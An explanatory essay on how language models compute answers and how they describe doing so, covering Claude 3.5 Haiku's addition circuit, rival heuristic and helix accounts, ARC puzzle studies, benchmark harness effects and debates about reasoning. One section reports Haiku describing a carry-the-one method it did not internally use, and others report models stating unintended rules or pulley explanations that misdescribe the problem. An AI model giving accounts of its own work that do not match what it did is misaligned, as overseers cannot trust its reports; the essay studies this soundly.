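Astronomers can also use Newton's law to answer questions that they could not answer from an ellipse alone. In 1846, they found Neptune close to the position calculated from the law, after small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on it. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, so the network's training data contained no irregularities of this kind.

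## Everyday addition in a large language model: the method used and the method described

Researchers can ask a chatbot how it reached an answer, which they couldn't do with the network that predicted orbits, and compare its reply with the calculation inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with the sum 36 + 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answered 95 and then described the method that children learn at school, but the researchers found a different method inside the model.

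### Tracing a calculation

The tracing technique comes from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*. Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they typically respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using up to 30 million artificial units, called features. In the largest version for Haiku, only 235 features were active at each token on average. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as numbers that end in 6.

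For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then remove the weakest connections. This leaves a diagram of how the model might have done the calculation. The diagram describes the substitute network, so the researchers test it by changing the same features in the original model.

The technique leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest set of features for Haiku failed to reproduce about 22% of the neurons' output, by the researchers' measure of error. In a smaller model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions.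 When the researchers trace a prompt, they add back the missing activity, which they can't interpret. They also take the model's attention as given, so the diagram doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

### How the model gets 95

The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what each feature responded to. They then traced how it computed 36 + 59 and found several parallel paths.

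One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

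The model combines these results to get 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be rough, since any value between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because it estimates the whole sum.

The features for pairs of endings resemble the single-digit addition table that many people memorise. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a feature for sums of 5 took its input directly from the two numbers. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same first and second numbers, so the feature's input totals for these two sums add up to the same amount as its totals for the other two. At least one of them must therefore also be above the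 threshold, and the feature would wrongly be active for it. Features for particular pairs avoid this problem.

The interventions mostly agreed with the diagram. When the researchers reversed the activation of the features for a final 6, the last-digit path weakened and the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so doubling the remaining digit does not explain both answers. Reversing the features for the numbers' rough sizes disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path.

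The model uses the same features even when nothing in the text looks like a sum. In one academic citation, it had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active here too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute an observation would end. This is good evidence that the circuit computes a sum instead of recalling the answer to a familiar question.

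### Heuristics or a helix?

Two earlier accounts of arithmetic in language models seem to disagree about whether the models have a general method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics". Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that they use a version of the Clock, a method of adding angles found in small networks trained on modular addition.

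| | Heuristics | Helix |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Main task | All four basic operations | Adding two numbers from 0 to 99 |
| Model studied most closely | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
| Neurons needed | About 1.5% of those in the middle and later layers | About 1% |
| Share explained | The circuit accounts for 96% of performance, and 91% of its most important neurons match a heuristic | Waves fitted to the important neurons give about 75% of the performance of the real ones |

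A heuristic here is a single neuron that responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of suitable answers. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others respond to features of just one of the numbers, such as whether it is even. Many of these neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and no single neuron determines the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on calculations where that type should help, and it fell less on others. When the model got a calculation wrong, it didn't lack relevant heuristics, but together they raised the correct answer's score slightly less than when it got the calculation right.

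The heuristics built up gradually during Pythia's training, and the researchers found no sign that these heuristics had replaced an earlier method. This differs from grokking. However, Pythia was already good at arithmetic at the first checkpoint the researchers examined, so they could have missed an earlier change.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how models represent numbers. They found that a model's activations for a number combine a position on a straight line, which represents the number's size, with positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and one circle make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which height represents the number's size. The researchers also use "helix" for a line combined with several circles.

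A model would add two numbers by adding their positions on each circle. The table shows this for 36 + 59, with positions given as fractions of a turn.

| Numbers repeat every | 36 | 59 | Sum, without whole turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | At or near 95 |

Several circles make neighbouring numbers easier to tell apart, as in the modular addition network, but these circles suit ordinary decimal numbers instead of a modulus of 113.

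The researchers tested the helix by replacing GPT-J's activations for one of the numbers with the values the helix predicted. This had 86% as much effect on the correct answer's score as the real activations did. For multiplication by 1.5, the figure was only 66%, and a general-purpose summary of the activations did better. The helix is therefore a good description of how GPT-J represents numbers when it adds them, but it probably doesn't capture everything GPT-J represents about them.

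The evidence for the Clock is weaker than the evidence for the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, which is where the Clock and the Pizza differ. They acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods in a model. The helix for the sum also influenced the answer less in Llama than in the other two models.

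The percentages for the two accounts can't be compared directly. The 96% figure shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right parts of the model, but not that heuristics fully describe what those parts do. The 75% figure is a more direct test of a description, because the fitted waves replaced the real neurons.

The two accounts may largely describe the same calculation at different levels. A neuron that follows the circle of 10 and becomes active only near one point on it will respond to, say, sums that end in 5, so it also acts as a heuristic. The addition traced in Haiku fits this reading, since its last-digit path does the job of the circle of 10 and its estimate does the job of the line and the largest circle. But Ameisen and colleagues also found features that waves don't describe well, such as one for numbers that begin with 9, and Nikankin and colleagues regard the waves as part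 of a more complex mechanism. The remaining disagreement is about whether the parts are organised enough to count as one algorithm.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gave stronger evidence that the accounts are compatible. It found that when Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The model does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving halfway round.

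They showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they inserted the activations for the answer to 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the tests that inserted month activations into sums, the model gave the predicted sum, or 100 more, over 60% of the time, and it never named a month. The activations also distinguished a sum of 9 from a sum of 21, although both correspond to September.

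Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the neurons there. The model uses the same neurons to add plain numbers, months, days of the week and hours. They form separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on one circle, such as the circle of 10. Together they carry out something like the addition on a helix, though a researcher who looked at only one of them might call it a heuristic. These neurons may not be the whole mechanism, because the researchers had to make the signals on the circles ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answers.

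Sharing neurons lets the model use one method for several kinds of question, but it can still make mistakes when converting the sum into an answer. For questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, the model often computed the correct sum, 30, but failed to name the right month. It was also surprisingly bad at explicit modular arithmetic with moduli of 7, 12 and 24. The small modular addition network, by contrast, could not do ordinary addition.

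Other models may add differently, partly because they split numbers into tokens differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained on addition from scratch learned circles when each number took up several tokens, because each token of the answer was then a sum modulo 1,000. When each number was a single token, what the networks learned depended on the procedure that adjusted their weights. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified account of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

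### The method Haiku described

After Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it to explain briefly how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the chat format had not made the model switch to carrying.

The description is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. But the trace shows no carried 1 and no separate addition of the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, where people presumably carry the 1, but learns to do them through whatever changes to its weights improve its predictions.

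The example shows that a model's clear and mathematically correct explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. It doesn't show that Haiku lied, because the researchers had no evidence that it represented its real method and chose to describe another. The trace also can't rule out that carrying plays some part in the activity it leaves unexplained. The example is one sum in a model from 2024, so it can't establish how often newer models misdescribe their methods, or whether training could make their descriptions more accurate.

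Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. But if a model writes out the carrying steps first, the digits become part of its input and can affect the final answer. These written steps might then describe the calculation accurately, even if the same model uses a different method when it answers in one word.

### How people add, and how they say they add

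People don't always carry either. Someone might work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1, or notice that the answer must be a little under 100 and use that as a check. From the 1980s onwards, the psychologist Robert Siegler studied how children solve simple sums. He found that the same child would remember some answers, count up from the larger number for others, and break harder sums into easier ones. He also showed that averaging results over many sums could make it look as if children used a single counting method. Averaging a model's activations over many prompts could likewise make several methods look like one.

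People also use a mixture of methods for arithmetic, so Haiku differs from them more in how it combines its methods. A person usually picks one method for a sum and perhaps checks the result with another, while Haiku estimates the size and finds the last digit at the same time, and needs both to get the answer. Llama's way of handling months is more familiar, since a person could also count August as month 8, add 6 to get 14, and subtract 12 to get February.

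People can often describe their arithmetic fairly well. When Siegler asked children how they had solved each sum, their reports generally fitted the time they had taken. But in a 1998 study, he and Elsbeth Stern gave second-grade children problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Most of the children said they had added and subtracted, but they had begun answering too quickly to have done both steps. Haiku likewise described the standard method after using a different one.

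Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such mistakes are common. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, without observing the process behind it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest something similar about Haiku, which would have learned its theory of addition from text.

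The comparison has limits, because people are often aware of the intermediate results of a calculation. Someone who carries a 1 while adding on paper can report it correctly because they have just written it down. A model's chain of thought resembles this written work more than its one-word answer does.

### Pulleys that aren't connected

A model can also give the right answer with an explanation that is wrong about the problem itself. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLMs have "mental" models*, tested language models on diagrams of pulleys, adapting methods from research on people's mental models. They first asked for each system's mechanical advantage, the number of times it multiplies the force of a pull. The models' exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but their estimates tended to rise with the true value. The estimates depended on relevant details, such as the number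 of ropes and pulleys, and not on irrelevant ones, such as rope thickness or ceiling height.

The researchers then had the models compare a working system with a fake one whose parts were not connected. The question did not indicate that one of them didn't work. On average, the models correctly gave the working system the greater mechanical advantage 84% of the time, but their explanations didn't mention that the fake system's parts were unconnected. In some, the models assumed that both systems were connected and worked out the advantage from the ropes supporting the load.

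Robertson and Wolff conclude that language models may have internal world models that are separate from the reasoning they write down. Their evidence is indirect, since they inferred the world models from the answers. The language models might have relied on a heuristic instead, such as preferring the diagram that looked more like one in a textbook. The evidence that the explanations were wrong is stronger. Carrying the 1 does give 95, even if Haiku didn't do it, but counting the ropes in a disconnected system doesn't give its mechanical advantage. A person who understood pulleys would point out that pulling the rope wouldn't lift the load.

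## Abstract puzzles: right answers reached by unintended rules

The pulley answers show why a test that scores only answers can mislead. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, is useful for studying this problem because each puzzle has an intended rule. Researchers can ask a model to state its rule and compare it with the intended one.

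Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule for the change and apply it to a new grid. Grids range from a single cell to 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. People usually see the colours, while language models usually receive a number for each one. The made-up puzzle below, which resembles a real one, uses grids with a single row.

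| | Colours | Numbers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red, grey, cyan | 2 5 8 | Grey (5) |
| Example 2 | Orange, orange, green, orange, orange | 7 7 3 7 7 | Green (3) |
| Example 3 | Brown, yellow, blue | 9 4 1 | Yellow (4) |
| Test | Blue, magenta, cyan | 1 6 8 | ? |

Most people would probably say the rule is to keep the middle colour, which gives magenta for the test. But the examples also fit another rule, which is to take the second lowest of the numbers that appear least often, or the only one if there is just one. In the first example, all three numbers appear once and the second lowest is 5. In the second example, only 3 appears once. This rule also gives magenta for the test. The two rules disagree on a row such as magenta, blue, cyan (6 1 8), where the middle colour is blue but the number rule gives magenta.

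### A new rule for every puzzle

Chollet treats intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a new skill from limited experience, as Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) explain in *PotARCin*. In ARC, the experience is a few pairs of grids, and the skill is applying the rule that links the grids in each pair. The puzzles rely on ideas that Chollet considers nearly innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry, so a solver needs little other knowledge.

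The modular addition network learned one rule from thousands of examples over thousands of passes, and training stored that rule in its weights. Its circuit works on new pairs of numbers, but that isn't evidence that the network could learn a different rule from three examples. A language model's weights normally stay the same while it solves an ARC puzzle, so it has to find the rule from the examples in its input.

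Training on many similar puzzles can still help, because the model may then only need to recognise which familiar kind of rule applies. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on the public training puzzles from the original ARC.

### From 3% to 92.5%, and a test with no instructions

A preview version of o3 scored 88% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in late 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a harder set, and scores on it were very low at first. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a third version, which replaces the fixed puzzles with small games.

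| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% (reported) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's context management | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |

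The score for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey that also lists a 54% result from 2025. The company Poetiq achieved the 54% by having Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise candidate programs, at $30 per puzzle.

A player in ARC-AGI-3 receives no instructions and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major format change since 2019 and lists exploration, planning and memory among the new abilities it requires. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses compared with people.

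GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that sends the model each new game state, returns the model's actions to the game, and determines what the model retains from earlier turns. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

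Memory seems to explain most of the gap. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", more than its best score with the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six when it could retain its reasoning and condense the conversation.

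Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9%, from one harness, against Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Astra's harness may be fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels with that harness.

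ARC Prize also reports that Astra built "compact symbolic world models" of the games. Astra used a shorthand it had made up to note where objects were, what the controls did and which actions to take next. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve one game's maze, added others for the guards and patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. These notes and programs are close to Craik's small-scale model, but Astra wrote them outside the network, so they are not evidence of a similar structure in its activations. The games also have fixed rules and goals, so they are much easier to model than most of the real world.

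### The rules behind the answers

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether right answers came from the right rules. The researchers used ConceptARC, an easier set of puzzles organised around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. They gave 480 test grids to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as text and as images, and asked for a rule as well as an answer. They then compared the models' rules with those from people who had worked on images in a 2023 study.

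Team members sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules captured the puzzle's concept, unintended rules fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect rules did not fit the examples. The table covers tests in which the models could also run Python code. The last four columns show shares of the right answers.

| Solver and format | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
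|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| o3, image | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, image | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| People, image | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

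On text puzzles, o3 got slightly more right answers than people did, but more than a quarter of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The percentages for Claude and Gemini on image puzzles are less reliable, because Claude got only 33 grids right and Gemini only 28.

The number rule in the opening example came from Claude, on a ConceptARC puzzle about the middle of a row. Gemini gave a very similar rule. In another puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule gave the right answer for every test grid in the puzzle, but a small change to the shapes would break it. The rule resembles the skin lesion network's reliance on rulers, but Claude found it from a few examples instead of a large training set.

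Some unintended rules are less fragile. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether an empty area was connected to the edge of the grid. This is a reasonable way to define "outside", though it describes cells and paths instead of containers. Beger and colleagues regard unintended rules as different from the ones the designers had in mind, not as wrong. The unintended column therefore includes both rules that would fail on similar puzzles and rules that might work well but few people would think of.

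The image results show the opposite problem. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid: 40.0% against 29.2% for o3, 14.4% against 6.9% for Claude, and 23.5% against 5.8% for Gemini. They often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Scoring only their answers would underestimate how often they found the rule.

### How far to trust the stated rules

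The rule a model states can differ from the calculation that produced its answer, as it did when Haiku described carrying the 1. Beger and colleagues found that the models' rules matched their grids more than 90% of the time, even when the grids were wrong. That agreement makes the rules more credible, but Haiku's description also matched its answer. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 test grids, they classified a model's rule the same way all three times for only about 55% of the grids.

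The comparison with people has gaps too. The 2023 study collected rules only for right answers, and the researchers could not classify 18.8% of them. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be smaller than it looks. People also never saw the puzzles as numbers, a format that might have led some of them to the same shortcuts.

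In another test, which did not depend on what a model said about itself, the researchers replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a newer model. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, but the symbols, unlike digits, have no obvious order. Over two runs, the model's scores fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 17% and 13% on ARC-AGI-2. The model seems to have depended on the digits, either because it used their numerical order or because it had been trained on puzzles written with digits. The symbols may also be harder for a model to process, which would explain some of the fall.

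The researchers judged stated rules only for the three models from 2025, so their results can't show how often later models, including those with very high ARC-AGI-2 scores, rely on unintended rules.

### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a test that works for people may not work for a model. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will both get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus, so a teacher can detect the misunderstanding by asking for the definition.

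To state this formally, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a *keystone* if, for every *f* in F<sub>h</sub>,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S implies f = f\*.

Any person who gets all the keystone questions right has understood the concept. A model's interpretation may lie outside F<sub>h</sub>, so it can get them all right and still misinterpret the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

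They conclude that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways. The formula supports a slightly weaker claim, because a test would still work if a model made errors that no person would make, provided those errors led to wrong answers on the keystone questions. Nobody can assume that they will, and ConceptARC gives some reason to doubt it, because different concepts were difficult for people and for models. People got 89% of the "clean up" grids and 61% of the "count" grids right, while o3 got 47% and 80%.

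In their main experiment, the researchers tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to recognise, produce and edit examples. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. The published failure rate for recognising examples is 0.55, but random guessing scores 1 on that scale, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

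The models also judged examples they had produced themselves. A model that consistently used a mistaken version of a concept should still agree with itself. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, but the rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and only 1.5% for o3-mini.

One objection is that a definition is a poor test of understanding, since a student can memorise one without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge this, and tried requiring models to recognise several examples correctly as well as define the concept. The models then did only modestly better on further examples. A more serious weakness is that no people did the same tasks. The researchers rely on examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make. Without human scores, it isn't clear how much of the gap between defining and using a concept is specific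 to models. The tests also can't always distinguish a misunderstanding from a slip, such as miscounting syllables.

### Five uses of one rule

*PotARCin*, the 2026 study by Beger and colleagues, applied this idea to ARC using five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, the models had to do five things besides solving it:

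- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- find a starting grid that would produce a given result.

The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five other tests on only 21 to 58%. On the team's 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1 to 8%. Kimi solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax in the usual way (63.4% against 72.9%), but passed all five tests on nearly twice as many (38.6% against 20.6%).

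Some of the fall occurs because, as in the seating puzzles, a single failure failed the whole set. To account for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and compared five different tests with one test repeated five times. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials and the repeated test in 20.2%. Without the task of making up a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore came from asking more questions rather than different kinds of questions.

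The study also found that models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then broke that rule in another test. Their wrong answers matched their own correct programs only 21% of the time. That low figure is almost inevitable, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, but it does show that these mistakes usually did not come from consistently applying a different rule. People who can state a rule perfectly may also misapply it, and nobody gave people all five tests.

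### Ten grids instead of one

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a simpler check on whether a model had found a general rule, testing it on ten grids per puzzle. They generated 1,600 new ConceptARC puzzles, each with three examples. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It got 63.5% of the grids right overall. If its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles, so it probably did find a reliable rule for some of them. The researchers tested only models with public weights, so their results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

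They also trained a much smaller network directly on the examples. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles, and with 24 it did so in 58%. Many rules can fit a few examples, and this network needed more examples to rule out the wrong ones. People seem to manage with three because they start with strong expectations about which rules are likely.

To see how Qwen3.5-27B grouped the puzzles, the researchers compared its activations after it had read all three examples. In 73.4% of comparisons at the layer where the pattern was clearest, the activations for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together than those for two that required different operations. The figure was 64.5% for puzzles that shared one of ConceptARC's concepts, and chance would give 50% in both cases. The grouping by operation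 remained almost as strong when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike.

The network therefore seems to represent something general about the puzzles, but not mainly the categories that the designers chose. Mondorf and colleagues did not test whether changing these activations changes the answers, so they can't tell whether the model uses the grouping. The grouping may still be a natural one. Half of ConceptARC's concepts are operations, such as copying or counting, and a person sorting the puzzles might also put all the recolouring ones together.

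## Criteria for reasoning, tested on a grokked network

People disagree about what reasoning is, so a model that finds the right rule for a puzzle may still not count as reasoning. The network that grokked addition modulo 113 is a useful test of the rival criteria, because researchers know unusually well how it works. It places the two numbers on several circles, adds their angles and picks the answer that fits best. If two people accept this description but disagree about whether the network reasons, they are disagreeing about the criterion. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that such verbal disputes muddle much of the debate about language models.

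| Criterion | Does the modular addition circuit meet it? |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Yes, for the sums in its table |
| More than a stored table | Yes |
| One principle behind many cases | Yes |
| Intermediate results that drive the answer | Only in a weak sense |
| Independence from subject matter | Across pairs of numbers, but no further |
| Finding new rules at the time of use | No |
| Taking the premises to support the conclusion | No |

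### Correct behaviour

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Millière and Buckner summarise a different, more recent case for judging by behaviour, made by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. People can reliably tell when someone has answered a question, and Cappelen and Dever think we should trust that ability when a language model gives the answer. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so they think evidence that a model has answered is also evidence that it has beliefs and intentions.

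The best argument for this criterion is that people already judge each other by it. We accept that a colleague worked something out without inspecting her brain. By this standard, the modular addition network reasons about its sums, since it gets nearly all of them right. Cappelen and Dever could disagree, because their argument relies on coherent conversation, which this network can't produce.

The main objection is that right answers can come from a heuristic. A defender can reply that this only calls for better tests, which check whether the behaviour stays correct when the problem changes. Millière and Buckner describe models that solved advanced maths problems but failed on variations of the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. They add that a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so failures must be interpreted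 as carefully as successes.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known recent test of robustness, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, made puzzles longer instead of rewording them. It used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 discs need 1,023.

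Shojaee and colleagues compared models that wrote a long chain of thought with versions that did not. The chain of thought gave no advantage on the easiest puzzles and helped on harder ones, but both kinds of model failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the models that wrote a chain of thought began to shorten it, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

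Alex Lawsen objected to the design within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He argued that the solutions for the tallest towers were too long for the models to write out, and that the models did well when he asked for a program that would print the moves. The study also used river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen pointed out that some of these were impossible, because six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. He later said his reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but the impossible puzzles were a real flaw in the study.

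Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They let the models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer had to be very long. The models still failed at around eight discs, which need 255 moves. But they succeeded on solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Part of the original finding therefore holds. A model that has the algorithm but can't carry it out for 255 moves is not following a rule reliably, though many people would also make a mistake in that many moves.

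Later results rule out the broadest conclusion readers drew from the study, that models of this kind had reached a general limit on hard problems. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem no AI had solved.

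The score shows that a model can now reach correct answers to very hard problems, but not how it reaches them, because the benchmark marks only the final answer. The benchmark also tests something different from the Tower of Hanoi, where the method is easy but hard to carry out hundreds of times without a mistake. The score gives little evidence of how the model handles small changes to familiar problems, where earlier models often failed.

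The modular addition network is robust across its whole addition table. But its sums don't come in longer versions, so it can't be given a test like Apple's.

### More than a stored table

Ned Block argued in 1981 that no amount of correct behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent. He imagined Blockhead, a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table. Any intelligence in those replies, he argued, belongs to the programmers who filled in the table. Two systems could therefore behave identically although only one was intelligent, so intelligence must depend partly on a system's internal processing.

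The modular addition circuit easily meets this criterion, since it gives the right answers for pairs left out of training. This is significant because the network had enough capacity to store the complete table.

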